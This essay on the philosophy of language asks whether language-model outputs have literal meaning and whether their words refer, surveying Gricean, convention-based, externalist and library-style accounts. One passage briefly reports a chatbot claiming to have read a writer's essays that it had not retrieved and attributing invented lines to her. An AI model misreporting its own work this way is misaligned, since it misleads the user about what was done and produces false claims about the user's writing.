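This is an analysis of speaker meaning, which Grice took as the basic notion and hoped to use to explain the meanings of sentences and words (Grice 1968, *Utterer’s Meaning, Sentence-Meaning, and Word-Meaning*). In 1957 he had suggested, as a "first shot", that what a sentence means in general is a matter of what people intend to achieve by uttering it. In the developed version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "The door is closed" means what it does because English speakers have a standard procedure of uttering it with the relevant intentions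 about the door. Nobody could learn a separate procedure for each of infinitely many sentences, so the procedures for sentences must follow from procedures for words and for ways of combining them.

Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, describes how philosophers after Grice tried to reduce sentence meaning to speaker meaning, speaker meaning to psychological states, and ultimately psychological states to physics. If this reduction succeeds, English sentences owe their meanings to the intentions of English speakers in general, but it does not follow that each occurrence of a sentence needs its own intention. Grice noticed a similar difficulty with traffic lights. A change to red means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody, such as the city council, meant this by the change. He thought there was still "some sort of reference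 to somebody's intentions", without saying whose.

Harris recommends treating Grice's programme as a theory of the psychological mechanisms by which people communicate, and giving up the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for meaning. Grice could then be right about people, but nothing would follow about text from a machine.

### The argument that models' outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a stronger requirement. Their argument runs as follows:

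1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has the right communicative intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The conclusion is about the words themselves. Many people who doubt that a model means anything by "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would still call the sentence true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it is even true. If the first premise is correct, the meaning of every output depends on whether models have intentions, which is a separate question.

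Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, which a person has when her thoughts explain her words. If a thought about the flying animal leads Sita to say "bat", she intends the animal. Such intentions need not be conscious or complicated. They grant that speakers do not consciously decide to follow linguistic conventions, and that children speak long before they have the concept of a convention. Requiring so little protects the premise from some common objections. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, notes that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without intending her caregiver to recognise her intention. That is a problem for Grice's second and third clauses, but the child still has an implicit intention, because a thought about the cookie explains what she says.

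Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first case is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". It can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they say which one depends on what the speaker intends. Suppose Sita says it after seeing something in the window that she takes for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat the sentence was about, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation.

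They allow an exception for second-hand reports. If Sita overhears the sentence and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. In her report, "bat" takes its meaning from the first speaker's intention.

The second case is a pair of sentences: "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will assume Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if they know Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, they will assume Sita was wearing hers. With other background information, they could take either woman to be wearing the other's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. On their view, if a model without intentions produced the sentences, there would be no fact about what it had literally said, so the output would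 be meaningless.

"Malik is quite tall" is true or false only relative to a comparison class. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, and the average for boys his age is between 102 and 109 cm. The sentence is therefore true if he is compared with other five-year-olds and false if he is compared with people in general. Again, they say, the speaker's intention selects the class, except when a model's answer takes its comparison class from the user's prompt.

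These cases show that something must select among the meanings English allows, and that in human conversation the speaker's intention often does. They do not show that a sentence is meaningless without that intention. Its words still limit what it can mean, so a sentence that could be about either kind of bat cannot be about trains. The exception for prompts is also large, because most chatbot output answers a prompt. For example, if a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the question already supplies the comparison class.

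### From ambiguous words to all words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognise that ambiguous and context-dependent sentences cannot support a conclusion about all outputs. They therefore generalise in four steps:

1. A word is in itself only a sound or a string of marks, which could have had any of infinitely many meanings.
2. Its standing meaning comes from linguistic conventions, which are arbitrary and vary with time and place.
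3. People can communicate only if they reliably settle on the same interpretation of what they hear.
4. The speaker's intention must determine which conventions govern a word on a particular occasion.

Their example for the last step is "There is something in the boot". In Canada a boot is footwear, while in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But among Canadians in Toronto, that intention is not enough for her to assert something about a car with this sentence, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

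The first three steps are hard to dispute. Without people who have beliefs and intentions, there would be no conventions, and so no English. The fourth step moves from the community to the individual speaker, and the "boot" example supports it only weakly. Other facts about the occasion can also determine which conventions apply. If a user writes in British English about a broken-down car, the conversation seems to settle what "boot" means in the reply. "Boot" also has two established uses, which many words don't. People might have used "Madrid" as a name for Lisbon, but they don't, so nobody needs a special intention to rule that meaning out.

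Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that marks count as English, rather than as part of some merely possible language, only because their producer intends them to. The dispute is then about what makes a string of marks a string of English words.

One could avoid this question by saying that a word gets its meaning from its conceptual role. Suppose that a model reliably moves from "A and B" to "A", and from "A" and "B" separately to "A and B". Its "and" would then have the usual meaning without a communicative intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical component called an AND-gate has the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood. They argue that the pattern amounts to logical conjunction only if "A" and "B" already express propositions. This is a good answer, but it only shows that "and" cannot be the first word to have a meaning. The objection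 no longer applies if convention gives the other words their meanings.

### How meaningless text could inform people

People learn things from chatbots, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain how text they consider meaningless can inform anyone. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has asserted nothing and the trail has no meaning, but Sita, who sees it, automatically reads it as English. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning and think readers give the same kind of meaning to models' outputs.

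Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about whether "bat" here refers to the animal or to the kind used in sports. The user takes it to mean the animal, because that is how one would interpret a rational and cooperative speaker, and because the sentence would otherwise be obviously false. The user can gain a true belief this way, and even knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that this is learning from testimony, since nobody has testified to anything, and they leave open exactly how the user learns from the answer.

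The idea that readers supply the meaning became famous in 2021 through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Bender defines a stochastic parrot, in a set of slides, as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues argue that people approach any text in a language they know as if someone were trying to communicate with them, and that if nobody is, the message they seem to find is an illusion created by their own understanding of language. "Haphazardly" describes the models of 2026 poorly, but the claim about readers does not depend on it, because fluent text would make the illusion stronger.

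This account can explain how people learn from models, but the comparison with the ant leaves out the models' reliability. If an ant's trail correctly answered a question about mammals, it would be a coincidence, and nobody could rely on the next trail. Models repeatedly answer such questions correctly when users read the answers as ordinary English, because developers trained them on text that people wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since a thermometer is also reliable without asserting anything. But this reliability gives a chatbot's user a reason that the trail's reader lacks to apply the conventions of English. The user may be pretending that there is a speaker, but it is less clear that they are also pretending that the words have meaning.

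Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a text can have meaning even if the device that printed it intends nothing. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves the words Carson wrote. They deny that models preserve meaning in this way. A community could speak English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the texts of both communities had the same statistical patterns, a model trained on either would end up with the same weights and produce the same strings. This is a good argument that the internal workings of a model trained only on text do not by themselves determine what its words mean. It is less of a problem for anyone who thinks the surrounding community determines this, since they can say that the same string is English in one community and English* in the other.

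### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as a choice among three claims, at least one of which must be false:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and Stone and Stojnić reject the second. Others reject the third, including the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

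One reason to keep the first claim is that critics of chatbots rely on it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it was reading "every word" when it had not retrieved the essays, and it attributed lines to her that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that to call these replies false, one must take the sentences to have their ordinary meanings. A sceptic can say instead that the replies are false on their most natural interpretation. Stone and Stojnić find this phrasing cumbersome, and they worry that the approach would make the meaning of human speech an illusion too. The awkwardness counts against the sceptic's position but does not refute it.

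Stone and Stojnić use the example of a doctor to illustrate the worry about human speech. Dr X wants a nurse to give a patient, Mary, her medication at six o'clock. He believes Mary is in Room 9, and his watch shows four. He points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. In a second example, Dr X accidentally sends the nurse a text message he wrote for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse tests a patient at four. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to say the nurse was under an illusion that the message meant anything.

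The first example shows that a speaker's words can express something other than what the speaker had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, because they don't think intentions are sufficient for meaning. They could add that Dr X intended to refer to the patient in the room he was pointing at, and that this intention made "she" refer to Jane. The text message is weaker evidence. Dr X wrote it with an ordinary intention, about a school test, so one can say it was meaningful and the nurse misunderstood it. Neither example involves words produced without any intention.

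### Slips of the tongue and the convention-based account

Slips of the tongue give Stone and Stojnić better evidence. A quiz contestant might intend to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but instead say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant didn't intend to mention rats, but the sentence is still about rats. It is false, and the contestant loses the point.

Stone and Stojnić explain this by how people produce words. When a person wants to mention a dog, the concept activates the entry for "dog" in their mental vocabulary and, more weakly, entries for related words such as "cat" and "bone". The most active entry is selected and determines the grammar and sound of the word produced. This process is automatic and sometimes selects the wrong entry, as when a speaker says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". On their account, which word someone has used depends on the entry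 selected and on the chain of earlier uses linking that entry to the word's coining. The sporting "racket" goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise is a different word, which began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound.

Once a speaker has produced a word, it has the meaning that the conventions of the language give it, whatever the speaker intended. Stone and Stojnić apply the same account to models. During training, a model comes to represent the two words spelled "racket" differently, because one tends to appear near "serve" and the other near "din". When it produces text, it selects one of the words it has acquired, whereas a wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand selects no word. The model's words can have meaning without the model taking part in the conventions itself, just as a chess program's outputs count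 as moves because they accord with the rules, even if the program has no intention of following them.

This account also explains Sita's mistake about the bat. A thought about the animal led her to select the word for the animal, so what she said was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main test case therefore fits both theories. The slip about rats supports Stone and Stojnić's theory, because the speaker selected a word that didn't match the intention, and the meaning was that of the selected word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the quiz contestant still intends to speak English, and that this general intention is what turns sounds into words. They would then have to give up the idea that a specific intention must determine what each word means. But their conclusion would still follow if models lack even the general intention. Human slips cannot test this reply, because people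 who make them still intend to speak their language.

The red glasses example needs a different treatment because its difficulty is about pronouns. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules settle what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the pronoun refers to Phil if the second clause describes a result of the first, and to Stanley if the clauses describe parallel events. As evidence that this is a rule and not a guess about the speaker's intention, they give a sentence that readers find defective: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan. If pronouns referred to whomever the speaker most plausibly had in mind, readers would take "her" to mean Thatcher.

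The Thatcher sentence is good evidence that conventions constrain pronouns more than one might expect, but conventions do not always leave a single reading. Stone and Stojnić accept that the sentence about Phil is ambiguous between two structures. Similarly, the sentence about the glasses might explain how Sita managed to see so far, or describe what she saw. If a model produces such a sentence and nothing in the surrounding text settles the reading, there may be no fact that decides between the two. A human speaker's intention could settle at least what the speaker meant. This is a real difference, but ambiguity does not make the model's sentence meaningless.

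### Uttering words as words

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green makes a more direct argument using a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A phatic act is merely uttering words as words of a language. The act is locutionary if the speaker also knows what the sentence means, and illocutionary if the speaker also commits to the content, for example by claiming that it is true.

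Green's example of a phatic act is the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means "the dog barks". Someone who knows only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb can still utter the sentence, and someone else can correctly report which words they said. The words keep their usual meaning, so the speaker may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of the same letters doesn't form words, because nothing about the way it settled was sensitive to grammar.

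The argument about models has three premises:

1. To produce an expression in a way that is sensitive to its grammatical structure is to perform a phatic act.
2. Language models produce text in this way.
3. Words that occur in a phatic act have their usual linguistic meaning.

So the words in a model's output have their usual linguistic meaning. Green also criticises Bender and colleagues for concluding that text with no communicative intention behind it has no meaning. The lack of an intention shows at most that the text has no speaker meaning.

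In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch rejects the first premise. Austin described a phatic act as uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to require that the speaker intend the words to belong to it. A fluent English speaker who coughs and makes a sound just like "go" has not uttered the word. Koch also uses Searle's case of an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who tries to pass as a German by reciting a line of German poetry he doesn't understand, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühn?" Koch says that the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce a German sentence. Koch agrees with Green that the names models produce refer, but thinks they do so because the models' design preserves the reference that names have in the training text.

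The cough is not a counterexample to Green, because it doesn't depend on the speaker's command of grammar. The soldier is harder for Green to explain. He may have memorized the line without knowing any German grammar, yet he seems to have uttered German words. This suggests that a speaker can perform a phatic act without being sensitive to grammar. But to refute Green's first premise, Koch needs the reverse case, in which something is sensitive to grammar, has no intention to speak the language and fails to produce words.

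It is hard to find, among the older examples, text that is sensitive to a language but has nobody's communicative intention behind it. Ants, waves, dust and coughs involve no intention to produce words, but they are not sensitive to a language either. Programs that print form letters or train announcements follow a grammar, but their designers chose what the text should convey. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that the intentions behind a model's design can give its outputs meaning too. Stone and Stojnić disagree, arguing that no designer decided what a particular answer should convey. If they are right, and if models have no intentions of their own, then chatbots produce a new kind of text, and judgements about ants and coughs cannot decide whether it has meaning.

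The convention-based account has the advantage here because it implies that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true and "Lisbon is the capital of Spain" is false, whatever prints them, and it involves no pretence. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, neither sentence is true or false when a model prints it, and the obvious difference between them is one of ersatz meaning. Their cases show that a language depends on people with intentions and that some outputs may lack a definite content, but not that every sentence needs its own intention.

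### Why meaningful output does not show understanding

Stone and Stojnić describe meaning as "a low bar". They imagine three chatbots that hold exactly the same conversation. The first is operated by people who work very fast, or perhaps by a demon with a human-like mind. The second mindlessly retrieves passages from a collection of texts and joins them with simple paraphrases. The third is a neural network. They argue that the sentences mean the same thing in all three cases, so one cannot tell from that meaning whether the chatbot that produced them understands anything.

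In *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, Neale credits Grice with distinguishing what a sentence means, what a speaker says by uttering it, and what the speaker means by it. On the convention-based account, a model's sentence has a meaning and, in context, a content that can be true or false. The account leaves open whether the model means anything by the sentence. It also leaves open whether the model has asserted that content, since asserting a claim may require being answerable for it.

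It also doesn't affect Searle's argument. Searle could agree that the notes he hands out of the Chinese room are meaningful Chinese sentences, because his point was that he doesn't understand them. Green's speaker of Swahili also produces meaningful sentences without understanding them.

A model might understand its users even if its replies had no literal meaning, just as a person can understand a language without being able to speak it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject this possibility, but their reason would be that models have no beliefs about what words mean, which they argue in support of their second premise.

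## Whether a model's words refer through the people who wrote its training text

If the words in a model's answer keep their ordinary meanings, "Madrid" refers to a city. Something must connect the word to the city, and a model trained only on text has had no contact with Madrid except through what people wrote about it. Several philosophers think this contact is enough. They rely on a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, which explains how people can refer to things they know almost nothing about.

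### How people refer to what they don't know

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts a friend that Peano proved this. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's message is a false claim about Peano. If "Peano" in the message referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true.

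On Kripke's picture, people first give someone a name in a kind of baptism, and others pick it up from them and pass it on. Luke's word refers to Peano because it belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to Peano, even if Luke knows nothing about the chain. The baptism is an idealisation, since many words have more complicated origins.

Putnam extended the idea to natural kinds such as trees. Many English speakers can't tell a beech from an elm. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. It refers to them partly because English speakers have long used the word for those trees, and partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts who can recognise them. Putnam called this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour.

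This view is called externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. It is widely held, but Baggio and Murphy have written an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen.

### From Luke to language models

A common argument is that models' words cannot refer because models receive only strings of symbols, and a string's form does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings in the training text have histories. People wrote "Peano" there to refer to Peano. If a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then repeats the mistake, its word may refer to Peano for the same reason that his does, even though neither has access to the word's history.

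Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They count chatbots' ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does. One might require members to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but models should be good at that, since it only involves relations between words.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. Once he has learned to use it well, most people would probably accept that his message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" refers to Peano. The case is good evidence that reference doesn't require perceiving the world. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and also writes "Get me out of here!", which he presumably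 means. He may belong to the community because he has wants and intentions.

### The intention that Kripke required

Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to their pet aardvark, the chain to the emperor ends there. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) gives a similar example of a dog called Castro. Without a condition like this, the owner would be talking about the Cuban leader whenever they called the dog.

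The argument about models is weakest where it requires an intention, because it is not clear that models can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Gary Ostertag has pressed this objection. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as the community does, which a small child can have without knowing what a linguistic community is. They don't claim that models have even this intention, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

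Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that models' outputs are meaningless, accept externalism but reject this use of it. "Weak deference" is their name for the claim that a word has its conventional meaning if its user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. They object that acquiring a word is not the same as deferring. On Kripke's view, someone who does not intend to defer gives the word either a new reference or none. They also deny that a general intention to belong to a community would be enough, because it might settle that Sita is speaking English but not which kind of bat she is talking about.

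The aardvark example is weaker support for this than it seems. The owner intends to name a pet, and the example shows that a competing intention like this can break a chain, but not that a chain breaks whenever the next user has no intention at all. Showing that would require a case in which someone repeats a name without any intention and therefore fails to refer. A student who mumbles "Peano" in their sleep after a day of revision might be such a case, but it is at least as natural to say that they mumbled Peano's name.

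The worry about ambiguous words is more serious. "Tom Jones" names a singer, a lyricist and the hero of a novel, and the training text contains uses of the name that trace back to all three. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many linguistic communities at once and that this could make their reference indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. The surrounding text will often help. If a user asks whether Tom Jones performed in Las Vegas, and the answer depends on what the model learned from texts about the singer, there is a good causal reason to connect the name to him rather than to the novel's hero.

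### Design in place of intention

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts that something must keep a name's reference constant between the training text and the model's later uses. In people this is an intention, but Koch argues that in a model it is the design, because developers build models to pick up words and apply them as they are used in the training text. On this view, the intention matters only because it keeps the reference constant, so anything else that does the same can replace it. Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds, such as "beech".

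In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler objects that Koch misdescribes training. He argues that the texts only supply data about which sequences of words are probable. Someone could count how often the word "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books, and it would be irrelevant to the count that Kant and A. J. Ayer meant something by their sentences. Wheeler concludes that training on texts in this way does not make a model the next link in a chain.

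Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence because the program mostly repeats published accounts. The comparison with counting also leaves out what the counting produces. Nobody could use a tally of "and" to talk about Kant, but a trained model uses "Kant" in much the same way as the people who wrote its training texts. This continuity of use is enough for Koch's argument, and it matters little that the model achieves it by calculating probabilities.

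Wheeler agrees that models' words refer, but thinks they do so because of what the designers intended. Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with a son who is also called Samuel, where both get automatic messages from the same bank. Nobody at the bank has either of them in mind when a message to "Samuel" goes out, but it is still addressed to only one of them. The general purposes of the people who set up the system are enough to determine which one. Likewise, developers design a chatbot to give true and relevant answers, and its names refer when the design succeeds.

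*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives a case against the view that the designers' purposes make a model's words refer. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to make a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences for another program. On this view, only the first team's model produces words that refer, even when both models print the same sentence, which seems odd. Koch's view can avoid this result if "built to" describes how the model works and not what its makers wanted, because the two models preserve the use of names equally well.

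### Doing without the intention

The philosopher Jessica Pepp drops Kripke's requirement that speakers have a particular intention. As Millière and Buckner describe her "austere" account, people can refer involuntarily, and children use names competently before they could plausibly have that intention. On this account, reference can therefore pass from one user to the next by mechanical repetition.

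The account still has to explain why "Napoleon" can become the name of an aardvark. The simplest explanation is that names keep their reference by default and that people need an intention only to change it. Names used by a model with no intentions would then keep their reference, since the model could not choose to change it. But if a parrot learned to squawk "Peano" from a logician, its squawk would also refer to Peano, and anyone who thinks that the squawk refers to nobody will want a further condition.

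The philosopher Emma Borg argues that models inherit reference by semantic deference to the linguistic community, according to Millière and Buckner. On Borg's view, a model's outputs mean what their words and sentences mean in the language, whoever produces them, but the model still lacks the original intentionality that agency or conscious understanding would require. Grindrod cites Borg's earlier argument that people may need intentions to establish linguistic conventions, but not every time they follow one.

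Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that something must still make a particular string an instance of an English word. Borg therefore needs to explain how the model's output is connected to the community, and Koch's point about continuity could provide that explanation.

### Models as consumers of names

Grindrod gives a fuller account of the connection, based on the work of the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans doubted that the intention Kripke described, to use a name as others do, was even sufficient. One of his examples was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. In Evans's telling, Marco Polo misunderstood it as the name of the island and passed it on, intending to use it as others did, but the name now refers to the island.

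Evans later proposed that each name has a naming practice, which includes the information a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers in the practice can recognise the person or thing named, interact with it and add new information. Consumers only take in and use what the producers supply, but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

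Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. They store a lot of information about the bearers of names, and can rephrase and expand on it when asked. Even early models such as BERT and GPT-2 did well on tests of identifying what kind of thing a name stands for. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, Barbara is a person, the UK is a place and the NHS is an organisation. But models are never producers, who deal with the things themselves, so they depend on people who do. This preserves something of the sceptic's view, since models do not take part in some of linguistic life.

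Evans said that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because the same name can belong to several practices. Grindrod's version drops this requirement and suggests that other facts, including what people say later, can settle which practice a use belongs to. Grindrod also shows that a similar result follows from Ruth Millikan's view that a word has its meaning because of the function that explains why people keep reproducing it. A model's word has such an explanation, unlike an ant's trail, because the ways people used the word in the training text shaped the model's weights.

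Grindrod's account improves on Pepp's mainly by requiring more than repetition. A parrot that squawks "Peano" has no information about Peano, so it isn't a consumer of the name. Luke is barely one, because his only belief about Peano is false. A model that can produce thousands of true sentences about Peano fits Evans's description much better than Luke does.

### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, which adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They start with a biography that says Shakespeare was born in 1564. The name "Shakespeare" refers to the poet in the author's manuscript and in every printed copy. It would still refer to him if a page blew into a faulty photocopier and the machine copied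 it by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the copies' reference derivative, because it depends on an earlier use by someone with beliefs and intentions.

Unlike photocopiers, which only reproduce existing sentences, models write new ones. Lederman and Mahowald examine this difference using two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a collection of texts. If it prints "Shakespeare", that word refers to the poet. If by a fluke it prints all of "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole has no meaning, because nothing connects the words to one another. The second program takes a sentence and swaps its names for others. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has considered it before, because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input.

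Lederman and Mahowald propose that a program must be causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Preserving grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. As a rough test, they ask what would happen if the training text were different. A language model trained on intelligible text produces mostly intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, so language models pass.

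They also help to answer Wheeler by pointing out that a photocopier responds to ink and not to words, but its copies are still copies of words. The low-level process doesn't matter as long as it reliably preserves the right high-level features. The proposal explains less well why a sentence has one meaning rather than another, since an ambiguous sentence is intelligible on either reading.

### Names for new things

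Models seem able to introduce new names, whereas a library contains only names that somebody has already given. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before.

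Their second example is a model that makes a new drawing out of text characters, names parts of it and describes it using the names. They did not run this test, but they argued in 2024 that it was well within models' abilities. Suppose that a model produces this drawing:

```
     ^
    /_\          *
    | |
  ~~~~~~~~~~~~~~~~~~~
```

It then adds: "Call the tower Velmar and the star Oska. Oska is to the right of Velmar." The second sentence seems to be true, and it would have been false if the star were on the left. The difficulty arises as follows:

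1. "Tower", "star" and "right" can inherit their meanings from the training text.
2. "Velmar" cannot inherit its reference to this tower, because the tower did not exist until the model printed it. If the training text happens to contain the name, perhaps as someone's surname, that chain leads elsewhere.
3. On the standard theory, a person who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing.
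4. So either the model has such an intention, or someone else's intention does the work, or names can begin without one, or "Velmar" does not refer to the tower.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might do the work, and find a problem with each:

- **People who rated the model's outputs in training.** A model without this training could probably name the tower too.
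- **The developers.** The case of the two teams applies here as well.
- **The user who asked for the drawing.** A random process could happen to produce the same request, with nobody intending anything by it, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising option, and the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have a theory of this kind, which interprets outputs so as to maximise what the reader can come to know. But suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains. People could learn about the weather from the frogs, yet the sound would not be an English word.

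They conclude that the problem disappears if models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that new names are therefore some evidence that models have these states. This fits interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Millière and Buckner report a less demanding solution from Pepp, who suggests that introducing a name takes only a basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, and that a model might have this ability through processing its inputs and its own text.

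Lederman and Mahowald's replies depend on judgements about unusual cases, and a defender of the library view could deny that a randomly prompted model names anything. They admit some sympathy for the position that models' new names don't refer, though it implies that an apparently true sentence about Oska and Velmar is neither true nor about them.

The drawing may also be less of a problem than they think. "Call the tower Velmar" follows an English convention for introducing names. If the model's other words have their ordinary meanings, the sentence seems to identify which thing the new name is for, and the convention could attach the name to that thing without an intention.

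The same explanation does not work for Marion Starlight, because the text never says who she is. The facts quoted above also fit Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, that must be because of how the model produced the text. The first example is therefore the better evidence for states in the model that resemble intentions, provided researchers can find a state that distinguishes the two men.

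New names are also a problem for Grindrod's claim that models are only ever consumers. Nobody gave the model information about Velmar, and the tower is part of the text it is processing, so it can describe the tower without relying on anyone's report. In this small domain, it comes close to being what Evans called a producer.

### Where these views stand in the wider debate

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies positions by three distinctions. The first is whether they attribute semantics to language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both. The second is whether that semantics is inferential, consisting of relations between words, or referential. The third is whether reference comes from internal or external causes. This gives 16 possible combinations, of which Søgaard has found people arguing for only five. Søgaard prefers a sixth, in which language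 models and chatbots have both inferential and referential semantics, and reference has both internal and external causes.

Koch, Pepp, Borg and defenders of the library view all attribute reference to models, with or without feedback, mainly because of external causes. Søgaard's scheme therefore places them close together, although they disagree about whether models need something in place of the intention Kripke requires of speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the opposite extreme and attribute semantics to neither models nor chatbots. Grindrod comes closest to Søgaard's own position, holding that a consumer of a name needs both a connection to the community's practice and a store of information.

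Søgaard's question is about semantic understanding, which takes more than inherited reference. The argument from Luke works only because reference requires so little knowledge. Luke refers to Peano while knowing nothing true about him except his name, and a photocopy refers to Shakespeare although a photocopier has no knowledge. If a model's word "Madrid" refers to Madrid in the same way, that is not evidence that the model understands the word.

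Inherited reference removes one argument against understanding, which is that a model's words cannot be about Madrid because the model has never encountered the city. It also allows the model's statements about Madrid to be true or false. But how people have used the words does not settle whether the model's internal states are also about the city.

The drawing is a better test because it can involve more than inheritance. A user might ask the model to move the star to the other side of the tower, and a few messages later ask where Oska is. To answer reliably, the model must track which name belongs to which shape and where that shape now is. That ability would be some evidence of understanding, even if "Velmar" had never strictly referred to anything.

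## Whether trained models have communicative intentions

"Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be true when a model prints it, even if the model means nothing by it. To mean something by it, the model would need a communicative intention, which works partly because the hearer recognises it. For those who think a sentence is meaningless without such an intention, whether the model has one also determines whether the sentence it prints means anything.

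### What would count as having one

The friend in Seville who says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" wants to tell someone where the embassies are. Suppose the other person answers, "I know, I did pass geography." The friend tries again: "I mean that you'll have to take the train, because the embassies are there." This exchange shows the main marks of a communicative intention:

- **A goal about a hearer's mind.** The friend wants the other person to believe something, and wants this openly.
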